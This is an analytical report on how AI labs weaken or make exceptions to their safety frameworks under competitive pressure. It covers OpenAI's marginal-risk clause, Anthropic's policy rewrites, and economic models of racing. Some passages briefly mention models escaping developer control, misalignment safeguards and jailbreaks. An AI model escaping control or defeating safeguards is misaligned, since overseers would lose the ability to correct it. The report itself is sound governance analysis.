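# How organisations keep dangerous capabilities and staff they cannot do without

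## When a safety rule meets something the organisation needs

Organisations that handle hazardous technology usually have written rules on what they will build, what they will sell and who may have access to it. A rule becomes hard to keep when it would take away something the organisation relies on, such as a product that brings in much of the revenue, a lead over rivals, or a specialist whose work nobody else can do. The organisation can then keep to the rule and accept the loss, or make an exception.

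Organisations had rules that conflicted with their needs long before artificial intelligence. After the Second World War the United States hired German scientists whom its own rules excluded. Governments that had agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, kept exempting farmers who said they could not manage without it. Since 2023 AI companies have faced the same conflict, because they have published rules about their most capable models and depend on selling those models.

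### Frontier labs and their safety frameworks

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities the lab considers dangerous and the protection it must have in place before it builds, uses or sells a model that has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published such a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

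Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab owes stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, sets one threshold at a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The protection consists of safeguards that limit harm from a model: training it to refuse certain requests, filters that catch misuse, monitoring, and security against theft of the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes an "if-then" structure in which the lab must have the safeguards if tests show that a model has the ability. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

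Following a safety framework becomes expensive when the safeguards are not ready. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for stopping a planned release, and eight for stopping development of the model altogether. These commitments began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### One ability, two uses

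Such rules are harder to keep because the dangerous abilities are mostly ones customers want. The knowledge of biology that speeds up drug discovery can also make biological weapons easier to develop, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this overlap among the reasons AI risk is hard to manage.

Software flaws are the clearest example of how the same capability can be both dangerous and useful. A flaw in a web browser can let an attacker take over the computer it runs on, and finding the flaw is the same work whether the finder reports it to the manufacturer or exploits it. A test showing that a model is dangerously good at this work therefore comes very close to showing that it is worth buying. In 2026 Anthropic gave approved partners a model called Claude Mythos that was very good at finding flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times what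 an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World, in *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had known of, and it could write working attacks on its own.

Rules about people create the same conflict. A rocket engineer's knowledge makes him both a security risk and valuable to an employer. One order can also combine both kinds of rule. *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that in June 2026 the US government barred non-citizens from Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5, and that Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not tell which users were citizens.

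### The forms an exception takes

A hypothetical lab has a single rule that it will not give customers a model that can find unknown software flaws until a misuse filter has passed its test. The lab can depart from that rule in at least six ways.

| Form | What happens to the rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | It stays in force, and someone permits one named use or person to depart from it | The head of security lets one hospital group use the unfiltered model for 30 days |
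| Standing exemption | Its own text leaves out a category of use or person | The rule covers customers only, so the lab's researchers use the model from the first day |
| Reinterpretation | Someone reads it so that it does not apply to the case at hand | Managers decide that a "preview" for 10,000 customers is not a release |
| Rule change | The organisation rewrites it before or when it would bind | A week before launch, "must pass the test" becomes "must have a plan to pass the test" |
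| Tiered access | Vetted users get the ability, and everyone else gets a version that blocks it | Banks that pass a background check get the full model, while the public gets one that refuses security questions |
| Missed deadline | It stays in force, its date passes, and the activity goes on | The lab promised the filter for 1 March, and in June it is selling the model and still testing the filter |

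The forms differ in the records they leave. A waiver carries a name and usually a date. A reinterpretation may leave no record, because on the managers' reading nothing happened that needed one. A deadline can pass without anyone deciding to miss it. The standing exemption in the table concerns a lab's internal use of its own model, including for research on the next one, and is easy to overlook because nobody breaks a rule. Real cases also mix the forms, and tiered access can be a safeguard or an exception depending on how the lab worded its rule.

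To understand a departure from a safety rule, we can ask who made the exception, what counted as necessity, what conditions applied, who outside the organisation could see it, and whether it ended. These questions are easy to answer for the hospital waiver. The head of security made the exception, and we can suppose the reason was that criminals were attacking the hospitals. It covered one customer for 30 days, the customer knew about it, and it lapsed. For the "preview", it is hard to say even who made the exception.

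### What waiting costs: an invented example

Every number in this example is made up.

A lab has finished a model that finds software flaws, but its misuse filter needs 60 more days. The model would earn $20 million a day, so waiting costs the lab 60 × $20 million = $1.2 billion. The filter's only benefit is to reduce the chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. Waiting for it cuts that chance by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion to society. If the lab's lost revenue counts in full as a loss to society, and is the only loss, society is $800 million better off when the lab waits.

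The lab's calculation is different because it would bear only perhaps a tenth of the damage from an attack, through lawsuits, lost customers and its own losses. Waiting is worth 0.002 × $100 billion = $200 million to the lab and costs it $1.2 billion. It therefore releases the model, even if nobody there is reckless or wrong about the risk.

Liability law can change how much of the harm the lab pays for. The lab breaks even if it pays for 60 per cent, because 60 per cent of $2 billion is $1.2 billion, and if it had to pay for all the damage it would wait. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For a change of 0.2 percentage points to weigh as much as $1.2 billion, the lab must stand to lose $600 billion, so a company worth less than that will go ahead with the release regardless of what a court might later order. Fines for breaking a safety framework are much smaller. Under the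 California law they run up to $1 million per violation, which is 72 minutes of sales at $20 million a day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance, which might help because an insurer would insist on minimum protections before a disaster. The paper also gives the main reason why liability alone may not change these firms' behaviour. Managers at many of them probably see falling behind competitors as a much greater threat to survival than a rare and uncertain lawsuit.

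If a rival is about to release a model with the same ability and no better filter, attackers will get the ability anyway. The lab's waiting then prevents only half as much, 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to society and $100 million to the lab. The lab was already going to release, so its choice does not change. But waiting alone now costs society $1.2 billion for a benefit of $1 billion, and even a law that charged the lab for every dollar of damage would no longer make it wait. The rival can truthfully make the same argument about the first lab. A rule that bound both would bring back the full 0.2 points, though the rival's lost sales would also have to be counted.

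### What the formal models add

The invented lab assumes that its own choices will not affect what its rival does. Economists have built models in which rivals respond to each other, and several appeared in late 2025 and 2026.

The closest to the example is the one by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each of N labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake, and it improves a lab's own odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

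N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody the hurdle is just r. The factor N is there because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, like the invented lab with its tenth. The second term is the contest for the prize. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the racing hurdle comes to 8.3 per cent a month, of which the contest supplies 7.5, and the common rule's hurdle is 0.25 per cent.

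The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one lab slows to the common pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of the one the common rule achieves, so restraint by one lab achieves less here than the halving in the invented example.

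These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, still almost seven times the common one. The direction of the result looks more reliable than its size, though the calibration breaks down if the transition is fast enough. The model also leaves out harm to anyone but the labs, so its common rule sets the pace that suits the labs jointly, which may not suit everyone else.

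Models differ on whether a bigger danger makes firms more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed g. Once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Profit grows at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Restraint cannot last when the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth both firms get by racing together. A race cannot last when the risk is above (1 − g)α, the extra growth one firm gets by keeping up with a racing rival. Between these thresholds, either pattern can hold, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Secrecy makes this middle range worse because the longer a firm can build unseen, the bigger the lead it can take before its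 rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything and a disaster ruins the loser as thoroughly as the winner. The size of the disaster deters nobody, because a firm suffers the same loss from it whether it deploys first or comes second. This model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's in what waiting achieves. Their leader lowers the risk by pausing, and its rival may pause as well. When Tan's firm waits, the rival deploys, and the same disaster arrives without the prize. In the invented example, this would mean that the rival removed the whole benefit of waiting instead of half. Liability that falls only on the firm that deploys restores caution in Tan's model if it is large enough (twice each player's own loss, with two players). Sharing out the prize also restores caution. Winner-takes-all is a strong assumption,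 since companies have so far kept selling models after a rival released a better one. Tan's result is therefore probably best read as the limit that the other results approach as the prize for being first grows.

The outlook is less bleak for everyday failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give a customer bad legal advice. The businesses suffer when the chatbot errs, so they pay for safety, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not reflect the full benefit of its safety work. Shifting part of the existing liability onto the supplier changes only the price, because the supplier passes it on. New liability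 makes accidents more expensive, which encourages spending on safety, but it also reduces the profits that fund that spending. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of any regulation and excludes catastrophes. The result gives some reason to expect the market to reduce everyday chatbot errors, but no reason to expect it to produce 60-day delays.

### Who decides what is indispensable

The invented lab can read the $20 million a day off its order book, but nobody can look up the 0.2 percentage points. Without the rival, society breaks even on waiting at 0.12 points, so an estimate of 0.1 justifies the release and an estimate of 0.2 rules it out. No method in use is precise enough to distinguish between the two. The Frontier Model Forum itself describes risk estimates in this field as mostly qualitative, and says the figures that do exist often come from consultations with experts. The people who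 know an unreleased model well enough to make the estimate mostly work for the company that wants to sell it.

The frameworks do little to correct for this. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. Companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about decisions as large as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Outsiders are badly placed to find out which. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessment of whether companies follow their frameworks is still limited,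 and there are no standard external audits.

An organisation can only learn for certain whether it can do without a product or a person by trying, and whoever says it can't would bear the consequences of the test. A manager who calls an engineer irreplaceable may well be right, but he also has an interest in saying so, because his project stops if the engineer leaves.

### The case for making exceptions

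A good rule can still have exceptions. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos from everyone until it was safe for general use, the 271 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox would have gone unfixed for longer, and anyone else who found them could have exploited them. Withholding a tool from both attackers and defenders can leave the defenders worse off, particularly if the attackers will soon get something similar elsewhere.

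A rule can also be too strict to last. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer may be unable to sustain a fixed standard when others do less. In 2026, to avoid falling behind competitors, Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt, as City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. A waiver limited to one customer and 30 days at least leaves the rule in place when the waiver ends.

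Under the alternative, each developer asks only how much risk its own model adds to what is already out there. The problem is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Each addition is small, and each developer can defend it by pointing to the others. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the hypothetical trillion-dollar attack together add about one point, or $10 billion of expected damage, without anyone having decided to accept that total.

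## Safety policies that give way to competition: OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework a right to lower its requirements in response to a rival. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) normally allows the company to release a model that crosses a capability threshold (High or, above that, Critical) only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer builds or releases a model that crosses such a threshold without comparable safeguards, a section headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI compare its own risk with the rival's and lower its requirements for that type of capability. OpenAI reasons that the rival's model would raise the danger for everybody and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

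OpenAI must meet four conditions to lower its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, although most of the necessary information about the rival's model and safeguards is available only to the rival. It must judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, a threshold the framework does not quantify. It must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

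OpenAI itself would check all of these. The clause does not specify who at the company would do so. For other decisions about safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision. Outsiders would have a role only at the end, when anyone could read the public acknowledgement and the rival could dispute OpenAI's account of the rival's safeguards. The framework lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside testers, and an adjustment it didn't announce would be hard to notice.

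OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the clause, and this less visible route may matter more. As part of its ordinary judgement of whether a model's safeguards are good enough, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not have to announce this comparison.

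### Why the comparison can make sense for one company

Other organisations' safety frameworks also refer to competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) looked at the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 and found some comparison with competitors' models in at least six. Its authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

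Anthropic's provision was the closest to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind allowed itself to relax security on a model if it was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download, and Amazon's wording probably allows the same comparison. Meta treated a model as critical only if the feared scenario would not happen without that model. If this test is read literally, neither of two equally dangerous models would count as critical, because either could replace the other. Williams and colleagues, however, found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

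For a single company the reasoning can be sound, because an attacker whom OpenAI's filter stops may use a rival's unguarded model instead. But this holds only if the attacker knows that the rival's model exists and what it can do, and can switch to it easily, which is less likely if he would have to run it on his own computers. Two unguarded models must also be no more useful to him than one, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths.

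The argument fits other kinds of harm less well. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people hurt depends on how many use it, so a second careless company with its own users adds to the harm. Similarly, if one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model could nearly double the chance that at least one escapes.

The facts are also hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell for certain whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. OpenAI would have to reach a firmer conclusion about another company's model.

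Using a competitor as the standard in this way is unusual outside AI. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Courts may not accept the argument either. Suppose a man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill even without working in that owner's mine, but in some jurisdictions a court would still hold all five owners liable.

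### Three labs and one weak filter: an invented example

Three hypothetical labs, A, B and C, sell equally capable models. Each has a filter that blocks 99 per cent of serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and attackers make 300 such attempts a year, 100 on each model. Then C cuts costs, and its filter blocks only 90 per cent. A and B each have a policy that lets them match the weakest filter on the market if they judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

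| What happens | Successful attempts a year if attackers switch freely | Successful attempts a year if attackers stay with the model they know |
|---|---|---|
| All three filters block 99% | 3 | 3 |
| C's filter falls to 90% | 30 | 12 |
| A follows to 90% | 30 | 21 |
| B follows to 90% | 30 | 30 |
| C repairs its filter to 99% | 30 | 21 |
| C repairs its filter, and A and B had never moved | 3 | 3 |

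If attackers switch freely, they all go to C as soon as its filter weakens, and 30 of the 300 attempts succeed. A and B are then each right that their own stronger filter achieves nothing. If they had kept those filters, the number would fall back to 3 once C repaired its own. Because they didn't, attackers move to A or B and the number stays at 30. No lab can lower it by strengthening its filter first, so by A and B's reasoning, none has a reason to.

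If attackers stay with the model they know, A and B were wrong from the start, since each adds nine successful attempts a year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" and also warn of a faster version, in which a single defector sets off cuts across the industry.

OpenAI's fourth condition would help, because a lab that must stay more protective than the rival it cites can only cite one with weaker safeguards. Once C had repaired its filter, the weaker of A and B would have no rival left to cite and would have to return to 99 per cent. The other would then have to follow. This works only if the labs keep rechecking, and OpenAI set no date or procedure for doing so.

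### Anthropic's promise and its exits

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended such policies to developers in general, but warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own.

Anthropic called its policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and ASL-4 would come later.

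Anthropic's promise had an exception from the beginning. The 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted its clause, Anthropic made the exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, but it did not have to stay more protective than the other developer. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

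### The security standard of May 2025

The policy first imposed a substantial requirement in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. ASL-3 included a security standard against theft of the model weights. On 14 May, eight days before Anthropic announced the new protections, a policy revision that weakened this standard took effect.

The security standard in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the March version, excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a government with great skill. The standard in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May version, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. The changelog records the change, but a reader could easily miss it because the executive summary and the table of thresholds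 describe the standard in the same words in both versions.

Anthropic argued that the biological threat depends on many people getting access to a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a single thief who posted the weights online would also give everyone a model without safeguards.

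Holden Karnofsky, who was advising Anthropic on the policy at the time, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people inside the company disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time they had. Anthropic therefore seems to have fitted the rule to the protection it could have ready. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would otherwise have held back Claude Opus 4.

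### Version 3.0

Anthropic made the larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version divides the company's old commitments into two groups. Anthropic will carry out some of them whatever others do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The rest became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

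Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so its claim of necessity rested on a forecast. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

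Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version, also argued that one company alone might be unable to meet some of the old requirements. Its example was SL5, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which calls it "currently not possible". But the old policy's ASL-4 standard corresponded roughly to SL4, one level lower, though Anthropic had warned that more security might be needed. In May 2025, Anthropic had also written that the safeguards in its table were achievable with enough investment and planning.

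Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will wait until it can match them. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased work, and the first delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Karnofsky rates both the benefits and the costs of these promises as "pretty low". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes them.

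In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a second GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default for future safeguards. It used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead. None of the protections already in place became weaker.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk, and a safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's policy also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, to approve the report if the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

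### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the rewrite and published his defence of it the same day, speaking for himself, not the company. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later.

Karnofsky wanted these safety policies to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and METR's first post had already suggested an escape clause for careful developers whose rivals rushed ahead. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

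Karnofsky thinks part of the policy worked. It made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because a public goal backed by the leadership led busy people in many departments to cooperate. That goal was ambitious but achievable. The higher thresholds, however, implied protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or a slowdown that amounts to one.

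This affected how the company judged its own models. Declaring that one had crossed a higher threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track. "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", he writes, but he wishes the pressure were not there. He expects the company to write more honest Risk Reports if an unwelcome finding no longer forces it to stop.

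He also considers whether Anthropic could pause to warn the world. The difficulty is a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. Anthropic had been in that position on biological weapons for more than nine months, despite a well-funded randomised trial. He thinks a company that paused there would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Some of those rivals would welcome a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

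Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right one day, and he has a private document on when it would be, but he doubts he could define those circumstances well enough to commit to them. More generally, he argues that a rigid promise about a fast-changing field can force a company into burdensome measures that do little for safety. Staff then follow the wording of the rule rather than its purpose, he says, and people turn against safety work altogether. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain".

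He believes that no frontier lab will stop for a significant time because of a policy like this, whatever it has promised, and sees little harm in admitting it. (In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which is short compared with the years he was discussing.) He wanted to make the change before the rule applied, because invoking the escape clause at the last moment would have taught other companies that they can drop commitments "as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient". He concedes that it is an open question whether public goals will push Anthropic's staff as hard as the threat of a halt did, but he is fairly optimistic.

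His account of the pressure is credible because it is unflattering to his employer. His assurance about the decisions is harder to rely on, because he helped to run the policy and his post gives outsiders no way to check the decisions he has in mind. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted ASL-3 without being sure that it had to, which supports him. But the pressure he describes came from standards that Anthropic could not meet, unlike ASL-3.

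A company with too much at stake to judge its own models could have outsiders judge them and keep the consequences attached to that judgement. Anthropic removed the consequences instead. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are both met: the report covers models powerful enough to speed up AI progress dramatically, and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. Karnofsky would ideally have set a somewhat lower bar, but he says outside review is new and risky for the company, and that reviewers without ties to its staff are hard to find.

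### What the critics answered

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another reply was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky anticipates this objection in his post, where he says that the revision took him a year of effort and that he would like future ones to take somewhat less.

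One critic accepted that people expected the policy to change, but had thought only its details would. The critic said that many people had supported the policy, and some had chosen careers, because of its "if-then" structure. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

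Others objected that he treats politics as a given. One commenter wrote that if incentives are forcing Anthropic to give up protections for people, it should be "screaming from the rooftops", and its chief executive should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender of the company replied that disclosing risks and inviting outside evaluators is how a company can prepare the ground for regulation. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money that Anthropic's leaders, including Karnofsky through his marriage, stand to make when the company goes public.

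Williams and Freund initially viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have brought far more scrutiny than a candid Risk Report will. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

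Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability. Neither would have set it back much against competitors. Competition explains why a company might refuse a years-long pause, but not why Anthropic left out promises like these.

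### Two documents, one of them enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but this does not necessarily make all of a company's safety promises legally binding. Anthropic addresses the SB 53 duty in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and leaves the statutory definition to Anthropic's compliance documents.

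The state can presumably enforce the compliance framework that the law requires, but probably not promises that appear only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can therefore weaken or break those promises without violating the framework. Anthropic mostly enforces the voluntary policy itself. A Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it, staff can report violations, and the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

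OpenAI has made the same division. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, as its own approach to the most serious risks. The legal document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a regulator might be able to establish little more than whether the company had followed its own process.

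Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal one has an advantage. If a company risked a fine for every ambitious goal, it would publish fewer of them, and Anthropic's Roadmap might not exist. But a customer or employee who reads a promise in the voluntary policy has to check that it is also in the legal one before relying on the state to enforce it.

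## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated Critical

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework. Four weeks earlier it had paused some of its work on the model for safety reasons. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on the clause that lets it lower them when a rival does. The important questions are therefore what the framework requires for a Critical model and who decides whether OpenAI has met those requirements.

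### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's framework sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI expects a High model to lead to more attacks of familiar kinds. It fears that a single actor could use a Critical model to cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems.

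A High model needs protection against theft while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High for cyber ability also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions it takes on its own initiative, before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

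OpenAI's April 2025 framework permits the development and release of a Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It forbids further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which the framework does not contain. It gives security practices and sample safeguards only for High models. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one.

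The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, works from two reports. One gives the results of the capability tests. The other lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept, subject to review by the board's Safety and Security Committee. No stage requires approval from anyone outside OpenAI.

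### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first had to apply the cyber rules to a High model in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI delayed giving other companies' software full access and limited the riskier security work to vetted professionals.

Those restrictions deal with misuse by people. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment, which would have broken SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it had to apply those safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions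 without human direction. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the new model's safety report. Indirect tests and OpenAI's own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, though OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that a weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

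The phrase OpenAI relied on does appear in the framework, in a column describing the risks of a High model. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not attach that condition to protection against misalignment, although it requires such protection only for large-scale internal use. Another passage also counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments the company can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, which suggests that the requirement still applies to a model without autonomy but is easily met. In practice the difference might have been small, since OpenAI could have submitted the same indirect tests as evidence. But it would have had to argue that it met the requirement, instead of deciding that the requirement did not apply.

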